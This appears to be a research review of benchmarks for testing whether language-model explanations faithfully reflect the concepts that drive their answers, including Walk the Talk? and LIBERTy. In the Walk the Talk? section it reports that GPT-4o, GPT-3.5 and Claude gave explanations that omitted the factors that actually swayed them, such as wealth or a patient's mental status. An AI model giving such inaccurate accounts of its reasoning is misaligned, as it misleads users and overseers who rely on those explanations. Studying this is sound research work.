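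Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the concepts in a model's explanations with those concepts' measured effects on its answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to age, traits and skills but never to gender.

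#### Measuring the effects and the mentions

A second language model, GPT-4o, did most of the preparation. It listed the concepts in each question, suggested alternative values, and rewrote the question with one concept replaced or removed. The model under test then answered each version 50 times. For a concept with the alternative values $V$, the effect is

$$\text{CE}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_v)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

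Here $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to the original question, and $x_v$ is the version with value $v$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$ is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. In the nursing example, the older applicant's share rose from 26% to 70%, which gives 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Unlike CEBaB's reference effects, this number measures how much gender mattered but not which applicant it helped.

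The other quantity is how often the explanations imply that a concept influenced the answer, averaged over the original and rewritten questions. It is 0 for gender in the nursing example. GPT-4o classified what the explanations implied. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in that question.

Calculating the effects directly from 50 answers would be unreliable. If an answer never appeared for the original question but appeared once for the rewritten one, the divergence would be infinite. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted a Bayesian hierarchical regression to the whole dataset. They assumed that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, tend to have effects of similar size, though possibly in different directions. The regression therefore gives more weight to a moderate change in one question if identity strongly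 affects the answers to most others, and treats the change as probable noise if identity rarely matters. This makes better use of a small number of answers, but it can understate a real effect that occurs in only one question.

They estimated faithfulness in the same way. They put mentions and effects on a common scale, then regressed mentions on effects, using information from the other questions to help estimate each question's result.

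#### What they found

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions about patients. A score of 1 means that mentions and effects line up perfectly. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
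| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The paper reports that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative than the ranking.

In one question, a rich man is checking an oven and a low-income man is asking for help with measurements, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined. When GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. When GPT-4o was the tested model, wealth had an effect of 0.64, but none of its explanations mentioned wealth. They cited the ambiguity of the question, although the question was just as ambiguous without the wealth. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations hid the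 influence of safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups.

GPT-3.5's explanations also didn't mention wealth as a reason for its answers, even though the model was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when the rewritten question made him the rich one. This bias goes against the usual stereotype. GPT-3.5 still had a faithfulness score of 0.72 on this question because the men's tasks, which it always mentioned, had an even larger effect on its answers.

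The same question shows a weakness of using a correlation. For Claude, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03, so there was almost nothing to explain. Its score of 0.45 (interval −0.18 to 1.00) must come from differences too small to appear in the rounded figures. GPT-4o's score of −0.34 is easier to interpret. A direct calculation from the published effects and mentions gives −0.50, which the hierarchical model moved towards the more positive scores of the other questions.

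In a medical question, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder collapses at cheerleading practice and is alert when she reaches the hospital. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor who relied on the explanation would look at the wrong evidence.

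#### How far the generated questions can be trusted

The circularity is weaker here than in the stance benchmark because the explanation being tested is a list of stated reasons, which doesn't gain from resembling GPT-4o's rewriting style. However, GPT-4o rewrote the texts, judged the explanations and was also one of the tested models. Matton and colleagues describe its work as generally good but with some errors.

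Swapping two people's wealth in a three-sentence question is much easier than rewriting a whole review, and a reader can quickly check the edit. Removing a symptom from a medical case is harder because other details may still imply it. If low blood pressure and a slow pulse point to the same diagnosis, removing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, making both appear to have no effect. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several concepts at once.

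## Counterfactuals generated from a specified causal model in 2026

For *LIBERTy*, Gilat Toker, Nitay Calderon, Ohad Amosy and Roi Reichart had a language model write both texts of each pair from scratch, with a causal model determining what each text had to contain. By contrast, CEBaB's crowdworkers edited existing reviews, and GPT-4 edited existing tweets for the stance benchmark. *LIBERTy* appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July.

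They did this because they saw a flaw in CEBaB. A person told to make a review negative about the food changes as little of the text as possible, and so does a language model given the same instruction. The two texts then agree because both were edited in the same way, whether or not a diner who had eaten badly would have written anything similar. They argue that scoring explanations against human edits shows how well a method can "mimic human editing" and does not assess causal effects. They were criticising their own earlier work, since Reichart had helped create CEBaB, and both Reichart and Calderon had worked on the 2023 study in which rewriting by ChatGPT did so well.

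The criticism is fair if the aim is to know what the diner would have written, but weaker if the aim is to know how the explained model responds to what a review says about the food. An edit measures this response fairly directly, because the reference effect is the model's real output on a text in which little else has changed.

### From equations to text

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Anyone who knows the values of the noise terms in a particular case can calculate what would have happened in that case if one variable had been different.

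One of the benchmark's three datasets simulates interviews between a nurse and someone from human resources. The explained model predicts whether the nurse has experienced no violence at work (0), verbal violence (1) or physical violence (2). The causal model draws the nurse's gender $G$ (0 for female, 1 for male), age group $A$ (0 to 2) and race $R$ (0 to 3) at random, and calculates the rest:

$$\begin{aligned}
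T&=[0.8A+\varepsilon_T]\\
L&=[0.3G+0.3R+0.2A+\varepsilon_L]\\
D&=[0.5G+0.4R+0.4+\varepsilon_D]\\
S&=[0.4A+0.1(G+R)+0.3(T+L)+\varepsilon_S]\\
Y&=[0.8+0.5(D+G)-0.2(A+L+R+S+T)+\varepsilon_Y]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $T$ is years in nursing, $L$ the type of licence, $D$ the department, $S$ seniority and $Y$ violence. The square brackets mean that the result is rounded to a whole number and kept within the variable's range.

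GPT-4o then writes the interview from the nurse's concept values, a persona made up of three invented facts about the nurse, and a template that fixes the questions. The prompt does not include the equations. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. Without personas and templates, it would therefore produce a single, rather generic text for each combination of concept values.

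To produce the counterfactual, the researchers follow Judea Pearl's three steps:

1. **Abduction:** recover the noise behind the original. For real data one has to infer it, but here the program recorded it.
2. **Action:** set the concept to its new value.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything that depends on the concept, using the old noise, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

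In the published example, James is a 43-year-old African American man who has been a nurse for ten years. He has the most junior licence, works in psychiatry and is an experienced member of staff. The researchers change his gender. They don't print his noise values, but the example is consistent with −0.1 for the licence, 0.8 for the department, 0.1 for seniority and 0.4 for violence.

| Variable | James | The same nurse as a woman |
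|---|---|---|
| Licence | 0.4, rounds to 0 (junior) | 0.1, rounds to 0 (junior) |
| Department | 1.7, rounds to 2 (psychiatry) | 1.2, rounds to 1 (intensive care) |
| Seniority | 0.9, rounds to 1 (experienced) | 0.8, rounds to 1 (experienced) |
| Violence | 2.1, rounds to 2 (physical) | 1.1, rounds to 1 (verbal) |

Changing the gender also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, as in the published pair. If the nurse stayed in psychiatry, the violence score would be 1.6, which still rounds to physical violence. The benchmark's reference effect is therefore a total effect, which includes effects through mediators such as the department, whereas CEBaB measures direct effects. This difference is deliberate, as the abstract of a Technion seminar on *LIBERTy* contrasts the benchmark with earlier resources that rely on "isolated edits".

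An explanation method is given James's interview but not his noise. James would have worked in psychiatry whether his department noise was 0.8, its actual value, or 1.2. No method can distinguish these two cases using the text alone, so the lowest reachable error is above zero here too, and nobody has measured it.

A benchmark can also control randomness in the text without setting the temperature to zero. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) reformulates a language model as a set of structural equations, so that researchers can ask how a particular sentence would have read after a change to the model. With the same idea, a benchmark could use ordinary random sampling for the first text, record the noise, and reuse it for the second. *LIBERTy* mentions this as an alternative to its personas and templates.

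### The three datasets and the human checks

The second dataset contains online posts by patients asking for medical advice. The explained model has to choose between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the equations, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease. The third dataset contains personal statements by job applicants, which the explained model rates at one of three levels.

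| Dataset | Concepts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 7 | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | 7 | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | 8 | 998 | 313 |

The researchers made three random concept changes to each test text, so the 3,247 pairs come from about 1,080 originals. CEBaB has three times as many pairs, but its reviews are far shorter. Each dataset also has about 1,500 texts without counterfactuals for training and testing the models being explained, and another 500 such texts for the explanation methods.

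Thirteen graduates checked 349 single texts and 312 pairs. They gave the texts average scores between 4.77 and 4.92 out of 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. They found the intended concept values in 100% of cases for disease, 97.9% for workplace violence and 84.7% for CV screening. The personal statements used for CV screening should each convey eight concepts, so on average they fail to convey about one. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content. If a statement doesn't convey the applicant's race, the reference effect of changing race mostly reflects other differences between the two texts.

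For each pair of texts, the annotators rated how likely it was that the same person had written the second text in a parallel world where one concept differed. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5 overall and 4.07 for CV screening. These ratings measure plausibility, but they don't establish that everything outside the causal model stayed the same, and in the published examples other details often changed.

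### How the explanation methods scored

The benchmark covers five explained models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 were trained on the generated texts, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o received only a prompt. Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the counterfactuals for the rewriting method. All the matching methods averaged the explained model's output over three existing texts that had the wanted concept value, and differed in how they chose them:

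- **Fine-tuned matching** uses the similarity of vectors from a DeBERTa trained to predict the outcome, such as the disease.
- **ConVecs**, which the researchers introduced, uses the similarity of the predicted probabilities for all the concepts.
- **Approx** looks for the same predicted labels on the other concepts and accepts one mismatch if necessary.
- **Sentence matching** and **pretrained matching** use general encoders with no training on the task.

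The table gives the combined error, where lower is better, and then the order-faithfulness, where higher is better:

| Method | Disease | Violence | CV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.76 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.69 |
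| Sentence matching | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| Pretrained matching | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 / 0.46 | – | – | 0.65 / 0.46 |

LEACE is a newer erasure method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to identify a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers applied it only to the disease data, because a symptom can be absent, whereas every nurse has an age. Its scores cover only the three trained models.

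Rewriting clearly beat matching on CEBaB, but here it had the worst average of any method run on all three datasets. Of the fifteen combinations of dataset and explained model, it had the lowest error only for GPT-4o screening CVs (0.43, against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching).

The comparison again lacks an explainer that always estimates zero effect, but the researchers published enough to estimate its score. They report the average sum of the absolute entries in each explained model's reference effects, which is about 0.5 overall. With three classes, an effect vector with that sum has a norm between 0.31 and 0.35. If the undefined cosine distance counts as 1, always estimating zero gives a combined error of about 0.55. Rewriting has the same average error, and on the disease data both rewriting and LEACE did worse. Most matching methods did only moderately better than always estimating zero.

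#### Is fine-tuned matching really that good?

The low error of fine-tuned matching is surprising because, on CEBaB, a similar encoder trained to predict star ratings did no better than picking a review at random. *LIBERTy* suggests that the trained encoder learns which texts are similar in ways that matter for the task. But such an encoder should also tend to pick texts with nearly the same prediction as the original, which would make the estimated effects too small.

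Fine-tuned matching had an error of 0.11 and an order-faithfulness of 0.93 when explaining DeBERTa on the interview data. The encoder is another DeBERTa trained for the same task, so it is nearly a copy of the explained model, which must help. Still, the encoder can't infer from James's interview whether a change of gender would have moved him to another department. These scores would be less surprising if the search had started from the counterfactual text, but the researchers describe a search from the original. The code would show which text was used.

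Leaving out DeBERTa as an explained model raises the method's average error from 0.34 to 0.39, which is still the lowest. The poor result for rewriting doesn't depend on this, since even general sentence similarity scored better on average.

#### Ranking the concepts

The next table gives the share of concept pairs that each method ranked in the right order across a whole dataset, averaged over the explained models. (A few of the printed averages don't quite match the scores for the individual models, so these are recalculated.)

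| Method | Violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ConVecs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Approx | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the concepts, did no better than a random ranking, which would average 0.5. This test is closer to ConceptSHAP's original purpose than the CEBaB test was, because it scores a ranking over a dataset, regardless of sign. The possible sign error in the CEBaB experiment therefore can't explain this result. Rewriting ranked the concepts in the interviews as well as Approx did, so its problems there are mostly with individual texts.

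### Why rewriting fell behind

The researchers' explanation follows from their criticism of CEBaB. Gemini edits a text, as CEBaB's crowdworkers did, and has not learned from data how this benchmark generates its texts. The texts available for matching come from the same causal model as the answers, so they reflect how the concepts vary together in that model. At least two other explanations are possible, and the published results allow some tests of all three.

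#### Total and direct effects

A rewriter that turns James into a woman and leaves the rest of the interview alone estimates a direct effect, while the correct answer is a total effect. This mismatch does not seem to be the main problem, because rewriting scored worst on the disease data, which have the fewest mediators. In those data, light sensitivity and nasal congestion can each make a headache worse, but the other five symptoms affect nothing else, so their total and direct effects are the same. Rewriting did best on the interviews, where gender, race and age all act through several other concepts.

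The researchers also compared four prompts for Gemini on the CV data, using the three trained models. They describe the one they call "Mediators and Confounders" as the best and used it in all their other experiments. The preprint's own table shows "Fix All" ahead of it on both measures:

| Prompt | What the printed wording tells Gemini about other concepts | Error / order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
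| Only Change | Keep everything else unchanged | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Fix All | Some of the listed concepts may need adjusting | 0.54 / 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Certain concepts must not change | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Certain concepts must not change, and certain others may need adjusting | 0.57 / 0.54 |

The prompt names are misleading. The researchers describe "Fix All" as instructing Gemini to hold all the other concepts fixed, but the printed prompt allows adjustments. "Only Change" is the one that forbids all other changes.

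If the description is right, holding everything fixed worked best, which contradicts the idea that rewriting failed because it ignored mediators. The strictest prompt did worst if the printed prompts are right, but this gives the idea only limited support. Allowing other changes lowered the error by at most 0.05, while Approx had an average error of 0.40 for the same models and data. Telling Gemini which concepts were mediators did not help either.

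Gemini may have lacked the information to determine how much to change them. In the CV equations, education is $[0.4(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E]$, with race coded as 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for White and 3 for Asian. Changing an applicant's race from Black to Asian adds 1.2 to the education score before rounding, enough to turn a bachelor's degree into a master's or a doctorate. A request to change only an applicant's race gives a language model no good reason to add a degree.

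#### The same writer for the candidates and the answers

GPT-4o wrote both the texts available for matching and the counterfactuals used as answers. A matched text may describe slight dizziness in almost the same words as the answer because GPT-4o received a list of symptoms already put into words, whereas Gemini has to choose its own wording. On CEBaB, diners wrote the candidates and crowdworkers wrote the answers, so matching had no such advantage.

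On the disease data, Rewriting's error exceeds that of Approx by the most for Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, the two explained models that had not been trained on GPT-4o's texts. The gap averages 0.27 for these two and 0.13 for the three trained models. If familiar phrases were the reason for the gap, it should be widest for the trained models.

On the stance benchmark, GPT-4 wrote almost all the candidate tweets and all the answers, but rewriting by ChatGPT still did far better than matching. Using the same writer for candidates and answers is therefore not enough to make matching do better. However, GPT-4 wrote its answers by editing existing tweets, while GPT-4o wrote the answers in the new benchmark from scratch. Rewriting did better than matching on both benchmarks with edited answers and worse on the one with answers written from scratch. This supports the researchers' view that resemblance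 between edits helped rewriting on CEBaB, although the benchmarks differ in many other ways, including the length of the texts.

#### The disease data

None of this explains why rewriting did so badly on the disease data. A rewritten post keeps the patient's job, hobby and family, as the correct answer does, while a matched post is about a different person. Five of the seven symptoms also have no mediators that a rewrite could get wrong.

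The chosen prompt may be partly responsible. In the disease graph, the only confounder for most symptoms is the disease itself. The researchers print prompts only for the CV data, but if they used the same approach here, they told Gemini to change the dizziness and keep the migraine, with no instruction to keep the other symptoms. Gemini could then make a migraine without dizziness convincing by describing the light sensitivity more strongly, which would hide the effect of the dizziness.

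Many of Gemini's rewrites may also have failed to change the symptom properly. The human checks covered GPT-4o's texts, and the researchers report no similar check of Gemini's. They could have checked the rewrites with the classifier they already had, which recognised the level of a symptom with 90.1% accuracy. Averaging may account for a little more of the gap, since the matching methods used three texts and rewriting apparently used one.

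The most informative experiment would swap the writers, with GPT-4o rewriting the posts and a different model writing the candidates for matching. This would show how much the choice of writer matters. Gemini-1.5-Pro is also old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model.

### Whether GPT-4o ignores demographic concepts

The researchers also used the pairs to measure how strongly each explained model reacts to each concept. They conclude that proprietary language models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. The table shows some of the figures for the interviews, and its last column gives the effect on the actual outcome according to the equations.

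| Concept | DeBERTa | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Age | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Race | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Department | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Years in nursing | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o is the only proprietary model of the five. It reacts less to gender and age than the trained models do, but its reaction to race is the strongest of all. It also reacts weakly to non-demographic concepts, such as years in nursing here and certificates in the CV data. A simpler explanation is that DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen learned the benchmark's rules from training examples, while GPT-4o was given none and so would not be expected to treat years in nursing as the equations do.

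These are total effects, so even GPT-4o's 0.72 for race doesn't show that race directly affects its output. The equations assign nurses of different races to different departments, and the department affects GPT-4o's output very strongly. The same applies to CV screening, where race affects an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it. A hiring model that gave weight to degrees and none to race would still show an effect of race in this benchmark. Testing whether a model discriminates would require pairs in which race changes but education stays the same. The equations could easily generate such pairs by holding the mediators fixed in the third of Pearl's steps.

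### Objections to the benchmark

#### Invented causes

The researchers adapted the interview equations from a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota, and drew on medical literature and US labour statistics for the other two datasets. They don't claim that the results are realistic. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model it explains, so it doesn't matter whether nurses' departments really depend on their gender as the equations specify.

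This is right for direct effects, which depend only on the explained model and the two texts, but only partly right for total effects. A method that perfectly predicted a hiring model's response to every possible personal statement would still get the benchmark's effect of race wrong unless it also had information about how much education the equations assign to each race. The reference effects therefore test both how well a method predicts the model's responses and how much information it has about the equations, and a poor score doesn't show which was lacking. Matching methods can get some information about the equations from the 500 texts they search, whereas Gemini was given only a list of concepts.

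#### Synthetic text

The researchers answer the objection that the texts are synthetic by pointing out that language models write a growing share of the text that real systems process. But the texts are also unusually explicit. James answers a question about his gender with "Sure, I'm male", and an applicant credits a "medium socioeconomic background" with giving her a strong work ethic. Real applicants rarely write like this. The explicit wording helps the concept classifiers, which were 90% to 96% accurate, and so probably helps Approx and ConVecs, which depend on them. They might benefit less from the wording of real personal statements, where a reader often has to guess an applicant's age or background.

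#### Differences that nobody asked for

A pair of generated texts can differ in ways that the causal model doesn't cover. In one pair, several differences don't follow from a change of gender or department. The male nurse is named James, but the female nurse is called only "Nurse". James says he trained for a higher licence before finding his calling in his present role, while she trained for the junior licence from the start. Two pairs of questions also come in a different order.

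In the published CV example, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium. The new statement also mentions leading teams and a proven track record, which might well improve a hiring model's assessment. In the disease example, GPT-4o had to remove a slight weakness from a patient's symptoms. It deleted the sentence about feeling tired, but added that the patient finds it hard to keep up with a young niece and nephew, which again suggests weakness.

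Temperature zero doesn't prevent such changes. It makes the same prompt give the same text, but one different word early on can alter everything that follows. The researchers write that the shared persona and template keep the narrative the same, and that a structural counterfactual doesn't formally have to overlap with the original in its wording. Both points are correct, and the pair is an exact counterfactual of the process that generated it. But a user who reads that weakness has an effect of 0.4 will take this to be the effect of weakness alone, when it also includes the effect of anything else GPT-4o changed.

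*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a study of counterfactual tests of language models in general, shows how large the unwanted part can be. The researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is almost no evidence about the effect of gender.

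As a control, for every targeted edit, Yang and colleagues have a language model paraphrase the same text, changing about the same share of words but not the meaning. They attribute an effect to the concept only if the targeted edit produces a larger change than the paraphrase. They applied this control to an earlier study, which had reported that medical language models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. But even with the control, they found a clear gender bias in the expected direction when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

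Such a control seems necessary for Llama-3.1 on the nurse interviews. Its sensitivity is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, although the concepts differ greatly in kind and in how much of the interview they affect. One would expect this if Llama reacted mainly to the fact that GPT-4o had written a new text. If so, much of what the explanation methods had to predict for Llama was noise, which would help explain why no method's order-faithfulness exceeded 0.56 for Llama on these interviews.

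The benchmark would need its own control, because its texts change throughout. One could have GPT-4o regenerate each original from the same concept values in a different order, then measure how much the explained model's output changes. An average near 0.2 for Llama would confirm the suspicion. The measurement would also show how much of the error of about 0.45 for Approx and ConVecs any method could remove.

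### A first use of the data

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the disease posts for a different kind of explanation. Calderon and Reichart worked on this study too. In the benchmark, the causal graph runs from the concepts to the text and is known in advance. The new study tries to discover a second graph, which serves as the explanation and runs from the text, through the concepts that the language model perceives, to the model's prediction.

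The method has four steps:

1. The language model predicts a disease for each post.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted diseases, and records for each post which diseases each concept seems to support.
3. It rewrites the posts over and over, changing one concept at a time, to produce combinations that are rare in the original data.
4. An algorithm for causal discovery looks for the graph that fits the resulting data.

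The third step also uses rewriting, which had done badly on these posts, but adds a check. The program accepts a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. Otherwise it returns a description of the error to the model, which can try again up to five times. Gemini received no such feedback in the benchmark.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Without seeing the benchmark's equations, all three models proposed concepts that matched the symptoms in them. This is encouraging, but the posts name their symptoms so explicitly that the test is not hard. The models disagreed with one another on which concepts to propose for film reviews and comparisons of two answers to a question.

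The researchers had no true graph to compare against, so they tested whether the concepts that point directly to the prediction in their graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts. On the disease posts they did, with accuracies of 0.63 to 0.67 compared with averages of 0.56 to 0.61 for the other sets. But a concept can predict an output without influencing it. The language model being explained also proposed the concepts, labelled the texts and judged its own rewrites, so its mistakes could carry through every step.

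The benchmark's 932 disease pairs would have allowed a more direct test. If a graph has no path from fever to the prediction, changing the fever should leave that model's prediction almost unchanged. The researchers used the posts but don't report a comparison with these reference effects.
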